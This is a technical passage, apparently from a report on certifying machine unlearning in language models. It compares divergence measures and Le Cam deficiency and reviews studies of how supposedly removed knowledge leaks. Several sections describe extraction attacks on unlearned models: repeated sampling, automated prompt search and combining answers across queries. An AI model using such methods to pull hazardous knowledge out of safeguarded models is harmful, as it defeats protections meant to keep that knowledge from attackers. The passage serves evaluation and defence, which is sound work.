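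### From KL to total variation

A certificate that limits a KL divergence also limits TV, through Pinsker's inequality:

TV(M, R) ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), holds for KL in either direction, measured in nats. In the running example, the forward KL of 0.0067 gives an upper bound on TV of 0.058, and the reverse KL of 0.0141 gives 0.084. These bounds are about six and nine times the true TV of 0.009.

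Pinsker's inequality is loose here because it has to hold for every pair of distributions, and the hardest case is an event that R produces half the time. A KL of 0.01 nats then lets M produce the event 57% of the time, which is the gap of 0.07 that the inequality permits. If R gives an answer once in a million tries, the same KL lets M give it at most about 1% of the time. An evaluator who knows that R's probability is tiny should therefore solve the KL formula for M's probability directly.

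Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the KL reaches 2 nats, because it then bounds TV only by 1, the largest value TV can take. A 200-token output reaches that point if each token contributes 0.01 nats. TV also does not bound KL from above. If M gives an answer one time in ten and R never gives it, TV is 0.1 and the reverse KL is infinite.

TV over the full text has the same problem with refusals as KL. A model that always refuses is at a TV of nearly 1 from an R that always guesses. Over graded answers, a model that never gives the hazardous answer is at a TV of only 0.001 from the R in the running example, so it passes, but a limit on forward KL would reject it.

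### Rare answers and repeated sampling

The TV of 0.009 is the distance for a single output. Over 100 samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, for M and 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, for R. These probabilities differ by about 0.54, which is sixty times the single-output distance.

The distance over n independent samples cannot exceed 1 − (1 − TV)^n, which is roughly n · TV when that product is small. For 100 samples at a TV of 0.009, the bound is 0.595, so the running example is close to the worst case. To keep the gap below 0.01 for someone who draws 1,000 samples, a certificate must require a TV of about 0.00001 per sample, and confirming a value that small takes a very large test.

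The same TV can also describe very different situations.

| Chance that R is right | Chance that M is right | TV | M's chance divided by R's | At least one success in 100, R | At least one success in 100, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.009 | 1.02 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 10 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.009001 | 0.009 | 9,001 | 0.01% | 60% |

In the first row, M adds nothing that an attacker would notice. In the last row, an attacker with 100 tries will probably get the answer from M, while R is useless to them. TV can't separate these cases because it subtracts one probability from the other, and the difference is small when the event is rare, but the ratio of the two probabilities does separate them.

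### Limiting the ratio

Max divergence is the logarithm of the largest such ratio:

D_max(M‖R) = max over outputs y of ln[M(y) / R(y)]

If D_max is at most ε, then M(E) ≤ e^ε · R(E) for every event E, because the inequality holds for each output in E and so for their sum. D_max is ln 10, or 2.3, in the running example and 9.1 in the last row of the table. It depends on the order of its arguments, and the useful order puts M first. A model that never gives the hazardous answer then has a D_max of 0.001 from R, so it passes easily.

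A limit on the ratio holds up much better under repeated sampling than a limit on the difference. If M's chance of success on each sample is at most c times R's, then its chance of at least one success in n samples is also at most c times R's, for any n. In the running example, these chances are 63% for M and 9.5% for R, a ratio of 6.7, which is below the limit of 10. So the evaluator can set the threshold without guessing how many samples an attacker will draw, though someone still has to check that R is safe at that number. This assumes that one success is enough for the attacker and that the attacker chooses the prompts in advance.

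A pure ratio can also be too strict. If R gives an answer once in a trillion tries and M gives it once in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, but neither model is useful. The problem gets worse over full texts, because the maximum depends only on the output with the largest ratio. If M can make each token up to 10% more likely than R does, the ratio for a 200-token answer can reach 1.1^200, or about 190 million.

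The usual remedy is the small allowance δ from the privacy-style definition of unlearning, applied here to outputs and in one direction only, since the worry is that M can do more than R:

M(E) ≤ e^ε · R(E) + δ for every event E.

When δ = 0, this condition limits max divergence to at most ε, and when ε = 0, it limits TV to at most δ. For a given ε, the smallest δ that works is the sum of M(y) − e^ε · R(y) over the outputs where that difference is positive. In the running example, allowing a factor of 2 (e^ε = 2) requires a δ of 0.008, a factor of 5 requires 0.005, and a factor of 10 requires 0.

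The allowance δ brings back some of TV's weakness. M may give an answer that R never gives with probability δ, and over n samples the chance of at least one such answer can be up to nδ. So δ should be far below one divided by the number of samples an attacker can draw. With a factor of 10, a δ of one in ten million and 10,000 samples, M's chance of at least one success is at most ten times R's plus 0.001. R's failure rate matters as much as ε, because if R is right 5% of the time, a factor of 10 allows M to be right half the time.

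### A precedent in copyright law

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) builds a copyright test on the same idea. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. The test, called near access-freeness, assigns each copyrighted work C a "safe" model, which is trained without C and serves as R. A model is k-near access-free if, on every prompt and for every C, its divergence from C's safe model is at most k bits. With max divergence, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce something substantially similar to C. The safe model could normally reproduce a long passage only by chance, so both probabilities are tiny.

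Vyas and colleagues chose max divergence and KL as their default measures, and one of their examples shows why total variation distance (TV) would be inadequate. Two models can be 0.01 apart in TV because one of them recites a protected text 1% of the time. Hardly any company would accept that rate of copying, even though many users would accept a 1% loss of quality.

Their result for KL requires the log ratio between the models to stay close to its average except with probability δ. A limit on KL then gives a bound of the ratio-plus-δ kind. The running example is far from meeting this condition, because the log ratio is −0.009 for wrong answers and 2.3 for right ones, with an average of 0.014. A limit on KL is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on the ratio when the hazardous answer is rare.

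The paper also shows how to build a compliant model. A developer splits the training data in two so that each protected work falls into only one half, trains a model on each half, and gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities. The developer then divides these probabilities by 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so that they sum to 1. Suppose each model recites its own memorised text half the time and the two otherwise agree. The TV between them is 0.5, but the combined model recites neither text, and every other output is only twice as likely as it was in either model.

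Removing duplicates would be hard for hazardous knowledge. Copyright protects wording, not ideas, so a developer can at least search for copies of the text. With a virus or an exploit, the ideas are the danger, and they appear in many documents in different wordings. Cohen (2025) reports in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that critics doubt developers can remove enough duplicates even for copyright.

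Cohen also proves two results that matter for any certificate of this type. The first is that for any k, however small, there is a model that is k-near access-free relative to pure noise, but from which a user can reconstruct the entire training set with probability above 0.99. Each answer leaks up to k bits, and the user combines them over many queries. This doesn't contradict the point about repeated sampling, because no single answer has to be a copy. When an attacker pieces a result together from n answers, the ratio for the whole conversation can grow to e^(nε). A hazardous protocol assembled from a hundred modest answers would be an example.

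The second result concerns prompts that depend on the training data. In the construction with two halves, k varies with the prompt, and the guarantee places no limit on the combined model's output where the half-models disagree completely. Cohen constructs a case in which a prompt that describes only a work's unprotected ideas makes the combined model output the work verbatim with probability 1. A certificate should therefore state one ε that holds for all prompts, rather than a typical value.

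Cohen's replacement, clean-room copyright protection, compares whole interactions, in which the user may send any number of prompts and base each on the previous answers. If any user would copy a work with probability at most β when using a model that never saw it, that user must copy it with probability at most κ when using the real model. With "user" changed to "attacker" and "copy" to "succeed", this is close to the guarantee a removal certificate should provide against prompting.

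### Leakage over many samples

Most unlearning tests use one greedy output per question, which the model builds by always taking its most probable next token. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, drew many samples per question instead. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had modified to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Its greedy outputs suggested that the unlearning had worked. For each question, they used the samples to compute an upper confidence limit on the chance that the next sample would contain the key word of the answer. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

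An upper confidence limit is higher than the observed rate, so this result does not mean that 38% of the questions leak one time in ten. It also lacks a comparison with R, and some answers about Harry Potter are easy to guess. But the sampled outputs contained correct answers that the usual test had missed.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) included the comparison in *Leak@k*. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. They drew 200 samples per question and averaged over all the ways of choosing k of them, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing k once. The figures below are for a one-billion-parameter model on TOFU, with a second model judging whether each answer implies the correct one. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains a model to make the answers it should forget less likely than they were in the original model. RULE,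 the paper's own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO's leakage at 128 samples is 0.745, but a retrained model that never read about these authors reaches 0.622, which must come from lucky guesses and somewhat lenient scoring. NPO's excess over the retrained model grows from 0.037 at one sample to 0.123 at 128, while the ratio barely changes, from 1.22 to 1.20. These figures are averages over questions, so they could mask one that leaks badly. RULE leaks far less than the retrained model, so it has learned to avoid correct answers that an ignorant model would sometimes guess. That protects against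 this kind of prompter, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Scholten and colleagues proposed making the model's answers to questions it was trained to forget less varied, so that sampling would reveal less. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this, NPO with the addition leaked slightly more than plain NPO, scoring 0.246 with one sample and 0.764 with 128.

When sampling was limited to the few most likely tokens that together made up 20% of the probability, leakage stayed almost flat as the number of samples grew. It rose sharply with sampling from the full distribution. A company that serves a model can fix the sampling setting, but anyone with the weights can change it, so the certificate should use the full distribution unless it covers only the hosted service.

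### From the average prompt to the worst one

A small average TV, like a small average KL, doesn't rule out a large difference on an individual prompt. If the mean TV over 1,000 test prompts is 0.009, M and R could still have no possible outputs in common on nine of them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such prompts from a small test. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour, and finds that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks roughly as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further factor of ten, the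 worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, which makes it useful but too rough for a guarantee. An evaluator could compare the same forecast for M and R. But the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it covers many similar users but not an attacker who keeps adjusting the prompt.

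In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) studied how image classifiers behave on inputs close to the test inputs. They define residual knowledge as the chance that the unlearned model correctly labels a slightly altered version of a forgotten image, divided by the same chance for a retrained model. A ratio above 1 suggests that some knowledge of the image remains. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge under alterations too small for people to notice. In a smaller experiment, two unlearning methods came similarly close to retraining on the standard measures, but only one kept the ratio near or below 1.

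Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near the test inputs is inevitable, even for models that satisfy an (ε, δ) bound. They assume in the proof that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is a lot to assume of models that are supposed to be nearly indistinguishable. Two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree near some images, so part of the 7% may be noise. Hsu and colleagues leave text as an open problem because it has no obvious equivalent of a slightly altered pixel.

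*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the term "residual knowledge" to language models but uses it for a different quantity: the information about the forgotten data that remains identifiable in the model's internal representations. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this quantity correlated strongly with the success of adversarial attacks.

### Searching for the worst prompt

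The worst prompt is at least as bad as any that an automated search finds. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) ran such a search against unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 biology questions from WMDP. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly for four of the paper's six unlearning methods. IDKNLL trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

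| Unlearning method | One plain prompt | Up to 1,000 samples | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| NPO | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 21 | 24 | 31 |

All four look close to guessing on a plain prompt. The multiple-choice results don't establish Rybak and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge is still there. Their search could try up to 4,220 prompts per question and stopped as soon as the model preferred the right letter. If each rewording only drew a new random guess from a model without the knowledge, ten wordings would find the right letter 94% of the time. The low figures are ambiguous too, because the search could never change the answer of a damaged model that always prefers the same letter. Running the same search on a model that never learned the material would show how much of the 93% is recovered knowledge, but the experiment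 had no such control.

Their results on TOFU are harder to explain by guessing because the answers are free text. Plain prompts recovered between 0% and 4.75% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method, and the search recovered between 8.25% and 60%. However, the search used the hidden answer as a guide. In one printed example, the question is where an invented author grew up, and the improved prompt already includes the city's name. The model had named the city earlier without help, so that leak is real, but a success rate that includes such prompts overstates what an attacker without the answer could get.

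The ranking of methods also changed with the benchmark. The search recovered more from NPO than from SimNPO on WMDP (60% versus 33%) but less on TOFU (36% versus 60%), so a method's resistance on one set of facts is weak evidence of its resistance on another.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a distance that is small on plain prompts stays small on adversarial ones. TOFU's "Forget Quality" score measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model trained without them. Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 out of 1. Under adversarial prompting, 73% to 84% of the responses from models treated with these methods still counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% for the original model.

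Those percentages depend heavily on the scoring. Gupta and colleagues counted a response as a leak if an automated judge scored it above 0.2 out of 1, whereas the judge used by Rybak and colleagues classed answers scoring around 0.8 as not leaked. When people checked ten responses, they agreed with the automated judge on seven. The forget set had only 40 questions, and again nobody attacked the retrained model. Even so, under the same judge, the unlearned models leaked nearly as much as the original, although they had been close to R on plain prompts. This is fairly good evidence that closeness on plain prompts doesn't carry over to attacks.

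### Which bound covers which prompter

| Kind of elicitation | What the certificate has to bound | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from a known prompt | TV of at most τ on that prompt | M adds at most τ to the chance of a hazardous answer |
| n samples from prompts chosen in advance, where one success is enough | (ε, δ) on each of those prompts | M's chance is at most e^ε times R's, plus nδ |
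| n answers that the attacker combines, or prompts that build on earlier answers | Max divergence of at most ε on every prompt | M's chance is at most e^(nε) times R's |
| A large number of ordinary users | Forecasts of the highest elicitation probabilities for M and R | An estimate, valid for prompts from the same source |
| A search for the worst prompt | The maximum over all prompts, which nobody can compute | At best, a comparison of M and R under the same search and budget |

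The first three rows are theorems, but they need bounds that a test on sampled outputs can only estimate. The last two are measurements, and their usefulness depends on running them against R as well as M.

Even when every bound in the table holds, both models can still help an attacker who includes the missing knowledge in the prompt. The abstracts supplied that knowledge to the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues.

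None of these bounds applies to someone who has the weights. Vyas and colleagues point out that a network can satisfy their definition even if its weights encode the entire training set, as long as its outputs never reproduce the protected works.

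## What does Le Cam deficiency add?

Le Cam deficiency, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, measures how much more a person can do with one source of information than with another. KL divergence and total variation compare the texts that two models produce, but an attacker cares more about what they can work out from those texts. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly is as useful as one that answers every question correctly, once the attacker knows to reverse the answers. A model that always refuses is useless, although its outputs are as far as possible from those of a reference model that guesses. Le Cam deficiency correctly treats the always-wrong model as useful to the attacker and the refusing model as useless.

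### Experiments, kernels and Blackwell's ordering

A statistical experiment consists of a set of possible hidden facts and, for each one, the distribution of observations it would produce. *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives the example of a physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14. The physicist can count how many atoms decay in two hours, or measure how long a million decays take. The half-life is the hidden fact in both experiments, but the first produces a count and the second a duration, and it isn't obvious which is more informative.

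A language model fits this description if its training data could have contained different versions of a fact. Let θ be the version it did contain. M_θ is the candidate's output distribution after the developer trained on version θ and applied the removal method, and R_θ is the reference's output distribution for the same θ. If the reference never saw the fact and can't infer it, R_θ is the same for every θ.

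A Markov kernel takes an observation from one experiment and returns a random output, with probabilities that depend on the observation. Here the output is meant to imitate an observation from another experiment. The kernel has to be the same for every θ, because whoever applies it doesn't know θ. Passing a draw from R_θ through a kernel K gives an output with distribution K R_θ.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, ranked experiments in two ways. One experiment is "more informative" than another if a person using it can achieve anything that a person using the other can, in every decision problem with bounded losses. It is "sufficient" for the other if some kernel turns its observations into exact imitations of the other's. Sufficiency always implies being more informative, and Blackwell proved the converse for two possible facts. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons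 of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, which include every language model with a limit on output length. The paper then removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes, so the two rankings are the same. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls the less informative signal a "garbling" of the other. Information lost in garbling can't be recovered from the garbled signal alone.

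Many pairs of experiments have no ranking. Suppose the true answer to a question is yes or no. R always answers "yes" when the truth is yes, and answers "yes" half the time when it is no. M always answers "no" when the truth is no, and answers "no" half the time when it is yes. A "no" from R is then conclusive, and so is a "yes" from M, but neither model's output can be turned into an exact imitation of the other's. Le Cam's deficiency measures how far the best imitation falls short:

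δ(R, M) = min over kernels K of max over facts θ of TV(K R_θ, M_θ)

In this example δ(R, M) is 1/6. The best kernel keeps every "no" from R and changes two-thirds of its "yes" answers to "no". When the truth is yes, the resulting output is "yes" a third of the time, compared with half the time for M. When the truth is no, it is "yes" a sixth of the time, compared with never for M. By symmetry, δ(M, R) is also 1/6, while the TV between the two models is 1/2 whether the truth is yes or no.

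### What a small deficiency guarantees

Suppose δ(R, M) ≤ ε, and let a loss between 0 and B measure how badly an attack goes. Then for every way of using M's output, there is a way of using R's output whose expected loss is at most Bε higher, whatever the hidden fact is. Mariucci traces this theorem to a 1964 paper by Le Cam. If the loss is 1 for a failed attack and 0 for a successful one, using M instead of R can raise the best achievable chance of success by at most ε.

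In the proof, an attacker who has R applies the best kernel to R's output, treats the result as M's output, and follows whatever plan would have worked with M. The result is within ε of M's output in total variation, so the expected loss changes by at most Bε. This is the same step that turned a limit on TV into a limit on expected harm.

Conversely, if R's users can always come within Bε of M's users, for every loss and every plan, then the deficiency is at most ε. So no other measure can give a tighter guarantee of this kind. A certificate also needs to state its scale for total variation. Helgeland (1979), in *Additional Observations and Statistical Information in the Case of 1-Parameter Exponential Distributions*, measures it from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every deficiency.

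The guarantee is one-sided, as is the claim that M gives an attacker no extra help. M can be far less useful than R without affecting δ(R, M). The opposite quantity, δ(M, R), limits how much worse off M's users are than R's, so it concerns usefulness. A developer could reasonably want δ(R, M) to be small on hazardous facts and δ(M, R) to be small on harmless ones. The Le Cam distance, the larger of the two, would be a poor safety certificate because a model could fail it by having too little knowledge.

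Total variation bounds deficiency from above. One available kernel passes R's output through unchanged, and its error is just the TV between the models, so

δ(R, M) ≤ max over θ of TV(R_θ, M_θ).

A candidate that passes a TV test for every version of the fact therefore passes a deficiency test with the same threshold. A limit on KL divergence in either direction also bounds the deficiency, by Pinsker's inequality.

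### Three models against a coin flip

Suppose the hidden fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and R answers by flipping a coin. The table compares three candidates with R. The last column gives the success rate of an attacker who knows how each candidate behaves.

| Candidate | TV from R | δ(R, M) | δ(M, R) | Attacker's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 90% |
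| Right 10% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 90% |
| Always refuses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Any kernel applied to a coin flip outputs "yes" with some probability a that doesn't depend on the truth. The first candidate outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 when the truth is yes and 0.1 when it is no, so the imitation is off by |0.9 − a| in one case and |a − 0.1| in the other. The larger error is smallest at a = 0.5, where both errors are 0.4. This equals the gain in success rate, from 50% with R to 90% with M.

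The second candidate has the same deficiency because its user can reverse the answers. It would look safer than a guesser on an accuracy benchmark. The third has a deficiency of 0 because the kernel can imitate it perfectly by replacing every coin flip with a refusal. A model that answers "yes" to everything also has a deficiency of 0, but its TV is 0.5.

When R knows nothing and there are two possible facts, the deficiency has a simple form:

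δ(R, M) = ½ · TV(M_yes, M_no)

The formula no longer includes the reference. A candidate has lost the fact if it behaves the same way whichever version it was trained on, whether it guesses, refuses or prints nonsense. Torgersen (1981), in *Measures of Information Based on Comparison with Total Information*, studied this special case, measuring the information in an experiment by the deficiency of a completely uninformative experiment relative to it. The largest possible value is 1 − 1/N for N versions of the fact (½ for two), so a threshold means little without the number of versions.

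Because the guarantee covers every loss, deficiency can be larger than the gain on the task an evaluator has in mind. For example, a candidate M might answer a four-choice question by always picking one of the three wrong options at random. An attacker using M can rule out that option and guess right a third of the time instead of a quarter, a gain of about 0.08. But M's deficiency relative to an R that guesses at random is 0.25. This value comes from a loss under which the attacker only has to name a wrong option, which an attacker using R fails to do a quarter of the time and one using M always does.

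Torgersen, in *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection*, notes that decision problems of no practical interest can dominate an overall comparison, and discusses comparisons limited to a chosen class of losses. A limited comparison would suit hazards, where an evaluator can list the tasks that matter. But someone then has to defend the list, and deficiency is attractive partly because it doesn't need one.

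### Repeated samples

If a kernel can turn one output from R into a perfect imitation of one output from M, an attacker can apply it to each of n outputs from R to imitate n outputs from M perfectly. Blackwell proved this for any number of independent repetitions. A small positive deficiency, however, can grow with n.

Suppose M answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and R guesses at random. The deficiency for one output is 0.1. An attacker who takes the majority of 100 outputs from M is right about 98% of the time, while 100 outputs from R still give no information about the answer. The deficiency for the whole set of 100 is 0.478, close to the maximum of 0.5.

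The running example behaves the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible answers, R picks among them at random, and M gives the right one with probability 0.01 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. The deficiency for one output is 0.009, the same as the TV. In 10,000 outputs from M, the right answer appears about 100 times and each wrong answer about 10 times. The attacker can therefore find the right answer by taking the most frequent one, without the ability to recognise a correct answer that earlier seemed necessary for repeated sampling to be dangerous.

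Torgersen shows that when the number of possible facts is finite and repeated observations eventually reveal the truth, they approach it exponentially fast. Later samples also matter less when there are few possible answers. By Helgeland's bound, converted to the scale used here, n samples over s possible answers have a deficiency of at most (s − 1)/(n + 1) relative to n + 1 samples. For a four-choice question, 99 samples therefore have a deficiency of at most 0.03 relative to 100. But Le Cam's *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations* (1974) gives examples with infinitely many possible facts where each further observation adds at least a fixed amount, however many have come before. In practice, this means treating all the samples an attacker could draw as a single observation and setting the threshold for that observation.

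### An error in the direction

The order of deficiency's arguments is easy to get wrong, and *Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) gets it wrong. The paper applies deficiency to transfer learning, where a developer trains a model on one kind of data, such as sharp images, and uses it on another, such as blurred ones. A common approach makes the model represent both kinds alike, which can destroy detail found only in the sharp images. Akdemir instead learns a kernel that degrades sharp images until they resemble blurred ones, and leaves the original data unchanged. In an image-classification test, the model kept its 81.2% accuracy on the original images, whereas a method that aligned the two kinds of image caused a drop of 34.7%.

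Akdemir's definition of deficiency and version of the risk theorem agree with Le Cam's, but Theorem 4.2 has the two directions of deficiency reversed. For a summary T computed from data X, Akdemir claims that δ(T, X) is always zero because anyone who has X can compute T. By the paper's own definition, that argument shows that δ(X, T) is zero. The theorem also gives δ(X, T) = 0 as the condition for T to be sufficient. The correct condition is δ(T, X) = 0, which means that someone who has only the summary can imitate the full data. Helgeland states the result correctly. Akdemir repeats the reversal when recommending which deficiency to minimise for transfer. Another of the paper's results can't be right as printed, because it gives a lower bound on deficiency that grows without limit, while deficiency never exceeds 1.

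Reversing the arguments would be a serious mistake in a removal certificate. δ(M, R) is zero for all three candidates in the table, since anyone can ignore M's answer and flip a coin. The certificate would therefore pass even the model that is right 90% of the time.

### Facts that could have been different

Deficiency is hard to apply to real hazards because the facts of biology come in only one version. A kernel may contain anything that doesn't depend on θ. If θ has only one possible value, the kernel can contain the answer, ignore R's output and reproduce M's output exactly. The deficiency is then zero for every candidate, including the model before any removal. Akdemir gives the same reason for requiring that kernels not depend on the hidden fact.

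Deficiency therefore needs a family of models M_θ, each trained on a different version θ of a fact. For real virology, training M_θ with a false θ would require literature from a world where viruses worked differently, and no such literature exists.

Invented facts could supply the family. A developer could write documents about 1,000 fictitious compounds, decide one property of each by flipping a coin, and mix the documents into the training data. After the developer applies the removal method, an evaluator who doesn't know the results of the coin flips tries to guess them from the model's outputs. If the facts are similar enough to treat as repetitions of one experiment, any success rate p above one half shows that the deficiency is at least p − ½. The developer doesn't have to train a reference model, because a model that never saw the documents could do no better than chance. TOFU already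 uses invented authors, but its score compares a candidate with a retrained model, not with versions of the candidate trained on other facts.

This seems to be the most promising way to make deficiency meaningful, but it would test the removal method, not the hazardous knowledge. The developer would still have to argue that the method works equally well on invented and real facts. That is doubtful when the invented facts appear in a handful of documents and the real ones are spread over thousands. Real facts also survive in related text, like the deleted passages that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues studied. An invented fact has no related text unless someone writes it, so it may be much easier to remove.

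Skills are even harder, because it isn't clear what it would mean for the ability to find software flaws to have two versions. An evaluator could perhaps invent a programming language whose weaknesses depend on coin flips and test whether a model can still exploit them, but that would cover only a narrow part of the skill.

### Kernels with unlimited computation

A kernel may also perform any computation, however long it takes. Suppose R can print a program's source code and M can output the input that crashes the program. The code determines which input that is, so a kernel could find it by trying every possible input. δ(R, M) is then zero, although M might save an attacker months of work. δ(R, M) is also zero if M can output a laboratory procedure that an expert could derive from published papers, because the kernel can contain those papers and carry out the derivation.

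This is a serious objection for safety. Much of the concern about hazardous capabilities is that a model could give an unskilled person something that otherwise takes expertise and time. Deficiency treats all of that as already available.

One reply is to restrict the kernels. Let δ_c(R, M) be the same minimum taken only over kernels that run within a computing budget c. It can't be smaller than the unrestricted deficiency, because there are fewer kernels to choose from. The risk theorem still holds with an adjusted budget, so an attacker with M and a budget b does at most Bε better than an attacker with R and a budget b + c. The proof is the same as before, except that the attacker with R needs the extra c to run the kernel. The certificate therefore allows M to save the attacker up to c of work, which a developer could set at, say, a day of computing.

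The budget should cover the tools attackers have, including other public models they could pass R's output to. As those tools improve, the same budget allows a more powerful kernel. But restricting the budget doesn't help with the problem of a single fixed fact, because a program that prints a stored answer fits within almost any budget.

Akdemir also restricts kernels, but does so because a computer can't search over all of them. The method uses a kernel trained from a limited family and replaces TV with a quantity that is easier to estimate. Akdemir notes that the guarantees then depend on whether the family contains a good kernel and how accurate the estimate is.

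Another reply is to measure usable information, meaning only what a stated class of decision rules can extract. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, show how to separate this from information that is missing altogether. They study a controller that reads a few features of a language model's activations and decides whether the model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. They divide the controller's excess loss into three parts:

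- the loss that remains even with the best possible rule, because the features lack information
- the extra loss from allowing only certain rules
- the extra loss from fitting the rule imperfectly

In one example, a legitimate request and a request to fabricate documents had the same values on the two features available to the controller. Raters had scored every response to both requests. A controller that could tell the requests apart would have had an average loss of 0.05, but no rule using only those two features could get below 0.3125, even with more training.

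The same division applies to evidence about unlearning. The linear classifier that Li, Pan and colleagues tried on RMU's activations may have failed because the information was absent, because a linear rule couldn't extract it, or because the classifier was poorly fitted. Only the first explanation is reassuring if the certificate must hold against someone who has the model's weights.

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, gives a version of Blackwell's theorem for a fixed budget. Each system has a set of decision rules, made up of those it can carry out within the budget and all random mixtures of them. One system does at least as well as another on every task with bounded losses exactly when its set contains the other's. This gives a precise meaning to "M gives no extra help within this budget", namely that an attacker can do anything with R that they could do with M on the same budget.

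Liu also shows that the ranking with a budget can be the reverse of the ranking without one. In the simplest example, the target is 1 if two hidden bits differ and 0 if they match. A system that sees only one bit can't beat chance however long it computes, while a system that sees both could be perfect. But if the only rule the second system can compute within the budget always gives the wrong answer, it does worse than the first. The unrestricted deficiency therefore isn't even a rough guide to the restricted one. Checking Liu's condition directly looks impractical for a language model, since the number of test tasks needed to map the set of rules that fit the budget can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions.

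Both replies give up some generality. A bound over all kernels and all losses holds even against attackers nobody has thought of, but it ignores the labour a model saves. Stating a budget brings that labour into the bound, but the bound then depends on how well the evaluator has guessed what attackers can do with their time.

### Prompts that depend on earlier answers

In the definition, the experiment is fixed before the observation arrives, but an attacker chooses each prompt after reading the previous answer. *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (Greenshtein, 1996) extends the theory to observations that arrive in stages, but only for zero deficiency, where the imitation is exact.

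When the deficiency is small but positive, imitating M one answer at a time gives a simple bound. Suppose that for every prompt and every earlier conversation, a kernel can use R to imitate M's next answer with a TV error of at most ε, whatever the hidden fact is. Then the TV error over a conversation of n exchanges is at most nε. For example, if ε is 0.001, the error over 100 exchanges is at most 0.1.

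The condition must hold for every prompt the attacker might send, and the maximum over all prompts is as impossible to compute as it was for total variation. A candidate that refuses all test prompts has a deficiency of zero on those prompts, but if an unusual wording makes it reveal the fact, its deficiency on that wording may be the largest possible.

### Estimating deficiency

An attack that works better with M than any attack can work with R establishes a lower bound on δ(R, M). An upper bound requires a simulator, a program that takes R's output and imitates M without access to the hidden fact. When R contains no information about the fact, a natural simulator is a set of sibling models that the developer trained on other versions of the fact and put through the same removal method. If no judge can distinguish M's answers from those of its siblings, M's answers don't reveal which version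 it was trained on. But sampled outputs alone don't prove the upper bound, because a judge that the evaluator hasn't tried might still distinguish them.

Mariucci notes that exact calculations of deficiency are rare. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) shows that when the sets of facts and outputs are finite, finding the best kernel for given weights on the facts is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. This is easy if a grader has sorted the outputs into "yes", "no" and refusal, because the kernel then consists of nine numbers. It is infeasible for full text, because the kernel needs a number for every pair of outputs, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion two-token outputs.

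Grading the outputs makes the calculation possible but can hide a leak. Suppose M refuses every question, but writes "I can't help" if the answer is yes and "I cannot help" if it is no. If the grades record only whether M refused, the calculated deficiency is 0, but it is 0.5, the maximum, for an attacker who reads the text. A real model is unlikely to leak the answer this clearly, but the length or tone of its refusals could depend on the hidden fact in subtler ways.

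Van Rooyen and Williamson used deficiency to explain when a compressed representation of data is good enough for any later task. They show that a representation works for every task if a decoder can rebuild the original data from it with a low probability of error, and that this probability limits the worst-case loss in performance. The decoder serves as the kernel. Akdemir's transfer learning also needs only one good kernel, so in both applications a researcher can look for one by training a network. The unlearning tests in WMDP, TOFU, *SHRED* and O'Brien and colleagues use accuracy, probability ratios or rises in score instead of deficiency.

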